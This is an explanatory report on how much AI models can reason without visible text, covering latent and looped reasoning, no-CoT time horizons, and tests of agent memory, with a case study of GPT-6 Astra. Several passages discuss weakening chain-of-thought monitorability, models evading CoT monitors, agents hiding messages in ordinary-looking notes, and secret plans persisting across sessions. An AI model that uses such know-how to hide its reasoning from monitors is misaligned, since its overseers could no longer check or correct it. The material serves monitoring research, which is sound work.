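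In continuous latent reasoning, the model reasons without turning each step's result into a word. Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the last layer's activations straight back into the first layer. Each step adds the depth of a full forward pass, so 1,000 steps make the computation 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this count assumes nobody can read the activations. That assumption may be wrong in some cases, since researchers can sometimes translate activations into words, but activations trained only to solve hard problems will probably stay unreadable.

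The figure can depend heavily on what counts as readable. In one family of methods, the model passes on a blend of several likely words instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat these blends as readable, because they are made from the model's ordinary vocabulary and, in practice, only a few lines of reasoning seem to matter. Redwood Research counts them as opaque, because they don't appear in the human text the model learned from. For a reply with 1,000 steps of reasoning, the two definitions therefore give figures that differ by a factor of 1,000.

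A model that writes text can still have high depth. The "full-bandwidth transformer", a design from August 2026, writes ordinary tokens but also passes the last layer's activations along with them. Its text is as readable as any other model's, but a chain of reasoning could bypass that text. In the experiments that Raschka summarises, a small model of this kind wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

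### Readable and unreadable memory

Suppose an agent works for a week and makes 1,400 separate calls to the 60-layer model, each building on what the previous one saved. At 5,340 steps per call, the whole chain of reasoning could be about 7.5 million steps long (1,400 × 5,340).

If the agent saves text, it produces something a person can read at least every 5,340 steps. The chain of reasoning is just as long, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass. Redwood Research applies the same rule to text summaries that replace older parts of a conversation and to written messages between agents.

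If the agent saves activations, the model can load them, work on them and save the result for the next call without the computation passing through readable text. This opaque chain could reach 7.5 million steps after a week and nearly 400 million after a year. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the model's layers, width and text length don't bound the chain's length. Someone could set a limit by counting calls instead, but a limit of several million steps would offer no real assurance that anyone understood the computation.

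The bound still applies to a model with an ordinary KV cache, because the software can rebuild the cache from the text. It stops applying only when the stored activations contain results that the model can't recompute from the text.

Redwood Research considers unreadable memory somewhat less worrying than latent reasoning because it loops more slowly. It also considers a definition that ignores loops that repeat only daily or weekly. For an agent with a goal that takes months, this definition would exclude the way an unwritten plan could survive between sessions.

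Text memory keeps the depth low but doesn't guarantee informative text. An agent could write "continue as before" and work out the rest again each time. It could also hide a message in ordinary-looking notes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention theoretical work showing that transformers can in principle do this undetectably. Notes, files and shared stores change how much an agent has to remember, which is a separate question from depth.

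### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

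OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring models' chains of thought is becoming harder, for reasons that don't depend on changes of architecture. He didn't mention loops. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm the use of looping, but the words he quotes don't go that far. Raschka, writing the week after the release, found no official confirmation that Astra loops.

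The rest is inference. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses at three or four loops. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, another essay on the dispute, illustrates the argument with 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but says these numbers are invented because OpenAI has published neither. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate open models have been getting deeper, an increase of that size would take roughly three to six years.

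A looped transformer with a chain of thought writes a token after each set of loops, so some of the alarm about these models comes from a misunderstanding. Kahn says a looped transformer produces no readable text except its final answer, but that is true only of pure latent reasoning. As Raschka says, reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much more like a moderately deeper transformer than like Coconut. A model that runs 32 layers twice, for example, has about the same depth as one with 64 layers.

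The evidence that Astra is harder to monitor is stronger than the evidence that looping is the cause. OpenAI acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instruct them to. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributes the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than "architecture changes". Raschka finds this plausible because more capable models generally make fewer mistakes and so write less. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but thinks greater depth could be a significant part of it. Outsiders can't separate the two explanations without knowing how deep Astra's predecessors were.

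The more serious worry is about later models. An ordinary transformer can't get deeper after training, but a looped one might. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who points out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for its number of loops and OpenAI had merely set it low. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

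Whether they will depends partly on whether extra loops improve results enough to justify the added computation, and the evidence on that is mixed. Nanbeige's developers got only small gains from a third pass, and training became slower and less stable. Raschka reports that a research model with 3.5 billion parameters could run up to 64 loops, and that its maths and coding scores kept improving well after its scores on a common-sense test levelled off at about eight loops. The savings in computing power also look smaller than some press accounts suggest. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power, but a September 2026 study that Raschka describes found a saving of only about 7 to 18% in training when it compared designs with the same computation per token and the same number of parameters. A saving of that size makes a few loops attractive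 but doesn't show that hundreds would be worthwhile.

### What a limit on depth leaves open

A circuit a few thousand steps deep can do a great deal if it is wide enough. A method Ken Batcher published in 1968 sorts a million numbers in 210 rounds, each of which compares many pairs at once and puts them in order. That is 4% of the depth of the 60-layer model. Geoffrey Irving, whom *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also quotes, has asked experts on circuits about this, and so far they agree that a limit on depth rules out much only if it is very low. A depth of 5,340 therefore doesn't rule out a model working out something dangerous before it writes.

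A high depth figure also doesn't show that a model can work out a lot before it writes anything down. Training may never produce weights that use the available depth well, and some of the counted steps don't help with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large open model, has an unusually high depth because it repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. This rescaling adds 12,200 steps to one path through the network, although it uses no learned parameters. Redwood Research accepts that counting these steps is a flaw in its definition of depth.

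Models of equal depth can also differ in ability. Running the same layers a second time lets a model do more with what it already knows, while new layers can also store new knowledge. In a 2025 study that Raschka summarises, looping layers improved models' performance on multi-step maths problems but barely changed how much information they could memorise. Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. If many agents exchanged activations instead of messages, their longest chain of sequential steps might be no longer than in one deep recurrent model, but they would do far more computation without writing it down.

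Two models with the same depth can differ widely in how much they can work out without writing. Researchers have trained models to do several steps of their usual written reasoning within a single forward pass. Redwood Research notes that this leaves the model's depth unchanged, because it has the same layers and vocabulary, but the model now writes down less of what it works out. Measuring how much two models differ in this ability therefore requires giving them problems to solve.

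## How much do current models manage without written reasoning?

To find out how much a model can work out without writing, testers give it problems, tell it to answer immediately and check that it wrote no reasoning first. Because a model might be good at arithmetic and bad at chess, they need a common scale for the results, such as how long the tasks take people. A model's *no-CoT time horizon* is the time people need for tasks that the model solves with a 50% success rate without a written chain of thought (CoT). The idea comes from the time horizons of full agents, which can write as much as they like and so manage much longer tasks.

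### Fitting a time horizon

The tester records how long each problem takes a person and whether the model solves it, then fits a curve of this form to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half for any k. If h is 10 minutes and k is 1, the model should solve 91% of one-minute problems and 9% of 100-minute ones. h and k are the values that best fit the results.

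Some questions are multiple choice, so testers correct for guessing. With four options, a model that is right 62.5% of the time counts as solving half of the questions. To see how much the result depends on the particular problems in the test, testers use a method called bootstrapping. They draw thousands of new sets of results at random from the original results, with repeats allowed, and fit the curve again to each set. The middle value of h across these fits is the bootstrap median, and the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval.

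This works best if the model solves nearly all of the shortest problems and almost none of the longest. If it still does fairly well on the longest ones, the horizon is longer than any problem tested, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used this approach on maths problems. He found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that horizons were doubling every nine months. GPT-6 Astra came out about nine months after Opus 4.5, so that trend would put its horizon at around seven minutes.

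### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

In September 2026, researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks covering maths, science, code, puzzles and other subjects. For 31 of them, the answer was a single token, so the model had to finish its work in one forward pass. From those 31, the researchers estimated Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The figure for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 was 3.0 minutes, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

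The estimate for Astra depends heavily on ten further benchmarks that the researchers made up. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks (GPT-5.5 did so on four), and few problems in the suite were long enough for it to fail. The fitted curve was therefore very flat, with k at only 0.28. It predicted 80% success on one-minute problems and 50% on 2.5-hour problems. With a curve this flat, small changes in the results change the horizon a lot. If Astra's odds of success had been a tenth lower on every problem, its horizon would have been 1.7 hours instead of 2.5.

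The bootstrap median was higher still, at 7.2 hours, and the confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problem in the suite. The researchers had to discard about 7% of the draws because the fitted curve was flat.

They didn't believe these figures. To bring the curve down, they imagined ten more benchmarks with problems that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. They also tried other numbers of invented benchmarks:

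| Invented benchmarks, starting at 2 hours | Bootstrap median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The lower end of the interval barely moves after the first invented benchmark, while the upper end falls from 219 hours to 37 minutes. The real results therefore support a horizon of at least several minutes, but the one-hour upper limit comes from the assumption.

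A commenter objected to this, arguing that the researchers had no evidence that Astra would score zero on two-hour problems and that, based on their own graph, it might well solve half of them. He would have concluded instead that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't follow the assumed curve, and that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes.

The researchers replied that the curve is no more informative when a model solves nearly everything. They pointed out that Astra does badly on some benchmarks with short problems, such as sudoku, so it would probably fail longer versions completely. They thought a 32-hour horizon without written reasoning was implausible. They accepted that their method wasn't very principled and that the suite needs longer problems.

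Their reply gives good reason to assume that Astra would score zero on some long benchmarks, but not on ten. They chose ten to balance the ten on which Astra scored almost perfectly, and a suite with other long problems could include some that Astra solves easily. Leaving out the benchmarks where Astra's performance doesn't vary, instead of adding invented ones, gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes. The researchers think this is probably too low because the omitted benchmarks include the tasks Astra is best at.

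Including the invented benchmarks changes Astra's 80% horizon much less, from one minute to a minute and a half. Testers who want to compare models might do better to use the 80% horizon until longer problems are available.

The two horizons alone can't establish that Astra is better, because GPT-5.5's interval is so wide, but the scores on individual benchmarks can. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

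### Twenty minutes of maths, fifteen seconds of KenKen

A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. The last column of this table gives the horizon Astra would have if the suite contained only that row's benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon (bootstrap median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup with up to ten hops | 63% | 100% | Too long to measure |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% | Too long to measure |
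| ARC-AGI-2 (visual patterns) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

In a lookup task, the model follows a chain of references, each leading to the next. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra made no mistakes even on chains of ten references. A model with dozens of layers has more than enough layers for ten steps if each step is simple.

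A sudoku is harder than a lookup to complete in a fixed number of steps. People usually solve one by filling in a digit, seeing what it rules out elsewhere and sometimes taking it back, so the right order depends on what they find. A model may therefore need a longer chain of steps, or have to track many possible grids at once. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the scores don't show what the model did internally.

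Human time is a poor guide to that difficulty. Astra fails at most KenKen puzzles that take a person one minute, but has an even chance of solving maths problems that take 24 minutes. The interval for the maths estimate is 17 to 41 minutes, although a single fit to all the results gives 15. Even 15 minutes is about twice what Greenblatt's trend would predict, assuming his problems were similarly difficult. So when judging whether a model can plan something without writing, it is more useful to know first what kind of planning is involved than how many minutes it takes a person.

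A model could also score highly on competition maths because it saw some of the problems and solutions in training, as both circulate widely online. Testing this requires new questions.

### Chains of facts

A multi-hop question is meant to require combining facts. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, for example, a model needs her birth year and then the host for that year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that the model may skip these steps because it saw her name close to "United States" in training, or may just guess a common answer. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

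Another way to rule out shortcuts is to train a model on invented facts, as in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). The models tested, including GPT-4o, couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real.

In September 2026, another tester wrote 24 new questions and put each of them to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported that neither model used any reasoning tokens. One group of questions asked which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one after whom a certain city had named its airport. The tester made the question harder by identifying the city less directly:

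| How the question identified the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Albert Einstein's birthplace instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra's limit seems to be about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The tester thinks a person who knew all the facts could answer the last question in under two minutes. Astra usually gets it wrong, even though it often solves maths problems that would take a person much longer.

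Astra can still follow ten references in a lookup task, probably because the references are in the prompt, where every layer can access them, whereas these facts are in the weights. If the model stores the fact for step four in its early layers, the computation may pass those layers before determining that the fact is needed. The tester suggests that Astra's reported looping would help by letting the model retrieve the fact on a later pass. That could explain a big improvement from a modest increase in depth, but a test of 24 questions can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as better training.

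OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people are less able to detect what it is doing.

### Room to think

A model's score without written reasoning can rise if the tester adds filler tokens before the answer. These tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, contain no information about the problem. In the grid from the previous section, they add columns but no rows, so they give the model more room but hardly any more depth.

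Two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same with and without filler tokens on common maths and question-answering benchmarks, according to tests cited in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). The paper leaves open whether larger models would benefit.

Counting from 1 to 100 improves the arithmetic of some more recent models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested this on 13 models, which had to multiply four-digit numbers and work out expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt began with ten solved examples. With counting, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on the expressions and from 72% to 82% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication but nothing on the expressions, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either.

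The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the expressions, but it is also among the least certain. The researchers inserted the filler into most models' replies themselves. They couldn't do this with Opus 4.6, and they warn that its result may reflect selection effects.

Astra also gains from counting tokens. On competition maths, where it scored 77% without them, ten tokens added about two points, 100 added 9.5 and 500 added 12.4, which cut its errors by about half. Another 500 tokens didn't help. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, 500 tokens raised its score of 89% by 3.7 points.

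Baherwani and colleagues found that the choice of filler matters a lot. Counting was the best of 17 kinds for Opus 4.5, but didn't help the open model Qwen3-235B in the same setting. When Qwen multiplied numbers without any solved examples, random numbers and the digits of pi made it worse, but with ten examples, the same fillers made it better. The choice shouldn't matter much if filler only gives the model extra columns to work on the problem, though that explanation suits multiplication well, because a model can multiply many pairs of digits at the same time and then add up the results.

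The researchers also examined Qwen's activations while it counted the variables in short pieces of code. As filler, a list of animals helped it much more than the Fibonacci numbers did. Copying the activations for the animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference, even when only the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers were copied. Copying activations from layer 70 onwards made performance worse. The filler therefore seems to influence the computation early, perhaps by steering later computation instead of holding partial results.

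In one experiment, the researchers prevented the model from using any earlier text, including the question, when it processed the filler. Qwen still multiplied better than without filler, so it can't have been using the filler to work on the question. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or where the answer fell in the text.

Greenblatt found in 2025 that repeating the question can also help recent models. A likely reason is that a model can use only earlier tokens when it processes each token, so on the first reading it processes the start of a problem before it has seen what it needs to find. A second copy lets it process the start again with the whole question available.

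A score measured without filler or repetition may understate a model's capacity. A tester who wants an upper estimate would need to try several kinds of filler, because one that helps one model may not help another. The gains in the study were still small compared with what the same models gain by writing out their reasoning.

### Keeping a word secret

The tests so far all measure what a model can work out before it answers, not whether it can keep something in mind from one message to the next. Models can easily retain information that is in the conversation. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* explains that the context window preserves the input, which largely removes limits on retention. Limits could still arise when the model has to manipulate the information.

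However, the context window preserves only written text, so if a model chooses a number without writing it down, there may be nothing to preserve.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested whether 17 models could hold a number in memory without writing it down. They asked each model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and inserted a reply confirming that it had. They then asked whether the number was 1, 2, and so on, putting each question 200 times, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation. If a model has picked a number and its answers match it, the proportions of "yes" answers for the ten numbers should add up to 1. For 11 of the models they added up to less than 0.05, because these models answered "no" almost every time.

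However, a total near 1 wouldn't prove that a model had a number in mind, because a model that hadn't chosen one would get the same total by saying "yes" a tenth of the time. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09, but its totals for other ranges were 2.03 with nine numbers and 0.08 with 20.

In another test by Huang and colleagues, the model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 runs. They attribute this to a lack of working memory. But when they named the object in every question, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 runs, so most of the failures must have another cause.

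Hangman is a cleaner test. The host thinks of a word, and the player guesses letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a host who sees only the public conversation can't play properly. Suppose the player knows that the word has four letters and ends in "zz", and guesses "a". A host who chose "jazz" must say yes, and one who chose "fuzz" must say no. The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so a host with no other information must be wrong in one of them, like an agent in the T-maze that has forgotten the cue. The KV cache doesn't help, because the software could rebuild everything in it from the conversation.

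The proof assumes that the host might have chosen either word. A model that always chose "jazz", or that derived its word from the player's first message by a fixed rule, could play without memory because it could work out the same word again at every turn. The theorem therefore applies only to hosts that choose freely, although the paper suggests that it applies to every host without private memory.

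To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was that one or one of four alternatives that fitted the clues equally well. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest, and if it hadn't already given the word away. Four open models played 50 games each under several conditions:

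- When the software discarded their reasoning after every turn, they passed 2 to 12% of the games.
- When it kept their reasoning hidden from the player but available to the model, they passed 82 to 98%.
- When it instead kept a short private note, which the model rewrote at each turn, they passed 76 to 100%.

The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. That is still more than a host needs, since 14 bits are enough to record one word from a list of 10,000.

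In a second game, the model played a patient with a particular illness, and a simulated medical student tried to diagnose the illness. Even with its full reasoning available in private memory, Qwen3-32B passed only 16% of the games. When it failed, the model itself had often named the illness.

These failures have little to do with depth. A deeper model could solve harder problems between messages but would still lose an arbitrary choice that no one had recorded, while a shallow model with room for 14 private bits could keep one indefinitely. A long no-CoT horizon therefore doesn't imply that a model can keep a secret plan for long. The model may be able to work out the same plan again from the same text, as with a fixed word in hangman, but it can't recover any arbitrary choices in the plan this way.

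Whether a commercial model playing hangman has somewhere to record its secret word depends on the software around it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed at the game when Baldelli and colleagues tested the late-2025 models. Anthropic's newer models have access to their earlier reasoning by default, so they can record the word there.

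## How can the memory an agent relies on be measured?

In the hangman games, models could keep a word secret with a private note of fewer than 100 tokens, but we don't know how much smaller the note could have been. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the games with tighter and tighter limits on the note's length, and check that the models depended on it.

### Requirement curves

A *requirement curve* gives the best possible success rate at each memory budget, for one goal in one environment. The memory requirement for a chosen success rate is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches that rate. In the T-maze, the curve is at 50% with no memory and 100% with one bit. If an agent has to repeat a random code of 20 binary digits, the curve is at 6% with 16 bits, 50% with 19 and 100% with 20. The curve never falls as the budget grows, because an agent can leave the extra memory unused.

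For a small environment with known rules, a computer can calculate the curve. The program by Delgrange and colleagues finds the best strategies for a given number of memory states, so running it with one state, then two, then three would trace the curve. It searches only strategies that make no random choices, and these may need arbitrarily large memory to match strategies that choose at random. Researchers should therefore report with each curve whether the agent may make random choices.

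Nobody can calculate the curve for a language-model agent working on a real codebase, so a tester has to estimate it by running agents at each budget and recording the best success rate found. Apart from chance variation, the measured curve lies on or below the true one.

A tester therefore learns more from a success than from a failure. If an agent reaches its goal 95% of the time with eight bits, then eight bits are enough for that success rate. If it fails, eight bits might still be enough for a better agent, or for the same agent with better elicitation (the prompts, examples, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance). The agent may have stored the wrong details, or stored the right ones and misread them later. To show that eight bits are too few, the tester needs an exhaustive search or a counting argument, like the one for the 20-digit code.

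A success shows that a memory budget is enough only if the budget covers every route by which information can get from earlier steps to later ones. An agent limited to an eight-bit note could also store information by renaming a folder and reading the name later. The tester has to block such routes or count them as memory. The tester also has to choose the answer separately for each run, because otherwise the agent's weights may already contain it.

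### Cutting off history and capping notes

The simplest test deletes everything older than the last n turns before each call to the model. Repeating it with different values of n shows how far back the agent has to look, but not how much it has to remember. The agent in the dispatcher's office needs only three bits, yet no window is long enough for it. An agent that relies on an old fact can also do well with a short window if it repeats the fact in every message, because the fact then never leaves the window.

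A tester can also remove just one kind of text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the developers of a model for agents, describes a test that removed the model's written reasoning from earlier turns. The developers say the model did consistently better with the reasoning left in, especially on long searches and software engineering. So the reasoning was useful, but the useful part could have been a plan, a fact or a half-finished calculation. A model may also do worse because a conversation with gaps is unfamiliar. To check for this, the tester can remove the same amount of irrelevant text. If the score falls just as far, the loss of information isn't the cause.

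More history doesn't always help an agent. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple balancing tasks that lasted 100 steps, such as keeping a quantity near a target. Each prompt contained the current values and the full history, though the history wasn't strictly necessary. In many runs, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began repeating their past actions or pushing one quantity ever higher, even though their context windows were far from full. The experiment doesn't establish that the history caused this, but a truncation test could. If the score rises when the tester removes old turns, the extra text is hurting the agent, because the best achievable score can't fall as memory grows.

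To measure the amount of memory instead of its age, the tester can have the agent write a short note at the end of each step. The software then deletes everything except the note, the instructions and the current observation. In the strictest version, the note must be one of N codes, such as one of eight letters, which limits it to three bits. The instructions can explain what the letters mean, since that is the same in every run. If the agent succeeds, log2 N bits are enough for the task.

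This also tests whether the agent can tell what will matter later, so the tester needs a comparison run in which the agent gets an ideal note the tester wrote. An agent that succeeds with the tester's note but not with its own is bad at choosing what to write. If it fails with both, a bigger note probably won't help. A run with an empty note shows whether information is getting through some other way.

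### Restarting and swapping

In a restart test, the tester stops the agent partway and gives a fresh copy only selected information, such as a list of finished jobs. If the copy completes the task as often as an uninterrupted agent, that information is enough, though the original agent may have been using something else. The tester may also have done some of the agent's work, since finding the three messages that matter in a log of 500 can be the hardest part of a task.

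The control is to restart the agent with no history, with the full history, and with an equal amount of irrelevant history. LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about old conversations, includes a similar comparison. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes one setting that contains only the conversations with the evidence, and two others that place them in histories of about 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens. A model that does well only in the short setting can use the information but has trouble finding it.

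A state-swap test shows what the original agent depends on. The tester needs two runs that look the same now but had different pasts. For example, the user asked for a red logo in one and a blue logo in the other, and both agents are about to open the drawing program. The tester swaps their notes and lets them continue. If the agent from the red run now draws a blue logo, and the other draws a red one, the notes determined the colour. Researchers used the same logic when they altered the Sokoban network's activations.

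Swaps can also give a lower bound on memory use. If a tester swaps N different notes into the same situation and the agent reliably responds to each with a different action, its behaviour depends on at least log2 N bits of memory.

A swap can miss memory that is also stored elsewhere. If the colour is also in a file name, changing the note may not affect what the agent does, even though the agent would have relied on the note without the file. The test also needs a control in which memory is swapped between two runs with the same relevant past, which should not change the agent's behaviour. If the behaviour does change, the swap itself is disrupting the agent. This is a particular risk with KV caches, because the stored keys and values depend on the text that came before them.

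### Fitting a controller to recorded behaviour

The tester can also record many runs without intervening and look for the smallest finite-state controller that behaves the same way as the agent. Text is too varied for this, so the tester first sorts observations and actions into categories such as "test failed" and "edited a file". The tester then fits controllers with one, two, four and eight memory states and checks how well each predicts the agent's actions in runs not used for fitting. If the predictions stop improving after four states, the agent behaves in these runs as if it had two bits of memory.

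The estimate covers only situations that came up in the recordings. A memory that matters once in 1,000 runs probably won't show up in 100. Coarse categories can hide differences in behaviour, while fine ones leave too few examples of each. The fitting program can also get stuck on a poor solution, as searches for controllers often do. The tester should therefore try the method on artificial recordings from a controller of known size to see whether it finds the right number of states.

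The tester can also replace the agent with the fitted controller. If the controller reaches the goal at the required rate, its size is an upper bound on the memory requirement, regardless of how the original agent worked. This holds only if the program that sorts the observations carries no information between steps.

### A hypothetical example

The results in this example are invented. An agent reads a message naming one of 16 servers, spends an hour on unrelated maintenance, and then has to restart the right server. The tester picks the server at random for each run. By the time of the restart, the message is gone, and the agent can carry only a note with a fixed number of bits. To find how many bits the agent needs to succeed 90% of the time, the tester does 100 runs at each of four note sizes.

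| Budget | Successes in 100 runs | 95% confidence interval | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 6 | 3 to 12% | 6% |
| 2 bits | 21 | 14 to 30% | 25% |
| 4 bits | 71 | 61 to 79% | 100% |
| 8 bits | 96 | 90 to 98% | 100% |

The last column comes from the counting argument used for the 20-digit code. With two bits, the agent can be right for at most four of the 16 servers.

Eight bits are enough, because the lower end of the interval is just above 90%. With four bits, this agent is clearly below 90%, but the goal may still require only four. Suppose the tester reads the notes and finds that in more than half of the runs the agent used one bit to record whether it had started the maintenance, which left only three for the server. The tester tells the agent to store only the server's number, and it succeeds in 97 of 100 new runs (92 to 99%). With three bits, an agent can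 succeed in at most 50% of runs, so the goal requires exactly four bits.

If the agent had scored 60% with two bits, the tester would know that information was leaking, since no agent with only two bits can do better than 25%.

The new runs matter because a tester who tries 20 prompts and reports the best score will overestimate the success rate. Higher target success rates also require more runs. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so even a perfect record only just supports a claim of 99%.

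### Following a plan that someone else supplies

An agent can fail at a long task because it forgot something, had a bad plan, or made a mistake while carrying out a good one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a plan in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing any reasoning.

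All but the smallest models got the first total right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The task requires very little memory. After 15 turns, the total must be between −1,485 and 1,485, which fits in 12 bits, and the model's previous answer was still in the conversation. A lack of storage therefore can't explain the failures, and neither can bad planning.

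Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The researchers conclude that managing the state is the difficult part. I think the models had trouble more specifically with updating the total while looking something up, since the old total was in view and they didn't have to retain it.

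Small errors also add up. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing corrects mistakes, the chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. This falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. On a 200-step task, an agent with 99% accuracy would succeed 13% of the time and one with 99.9% accuracy 82% of the time, even if neither forgot anything.

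In practice, accuracy per step doesn't stay constant. The researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then checked whether the model added the next number correctly to its latest total, even if that total was wrong. Models did worse on turn 100 when the history contained more errors. This was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect with a clean history. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not get worse as the share of errors rose.

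Cutting off old turns made Gemma 3 12B more accurate, and shorter windows worked better. The model needs only the list, the latest total and the next word, so the older turns mainly gave it mistakes to imitate. A tester who ran this model only with its full history would underestimate what it can do with very little memory.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves for D disks, or 1,023 for ten disks.

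In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models had to write out the whole solution as a list of moves. Most of the models could use up to 64,000 tokens. They solved small puzzles but began to fail at about eight disks, and their accuracy fell to zero as more disks were added. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The paper presents this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

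The puzzle requires little memory. An agent that can see the disks needs none, and one that can't see them can follow the shortest solution by counting its moves, because the move number determines the next move. For ten disks, the count takes ten bits. The models also had all their earlier moves in their context windows, although they had to work out the disks' positions from those moves.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test couldn't distinguish a model that was unable to solve the puzzle from one that didn't write out the full answer. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the failures began well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short by choice, and one model's output in someone else's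 replication stated that it was doing this. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. Lawsen also notes that some of the original paper's river-crossing puzzles have no solution.

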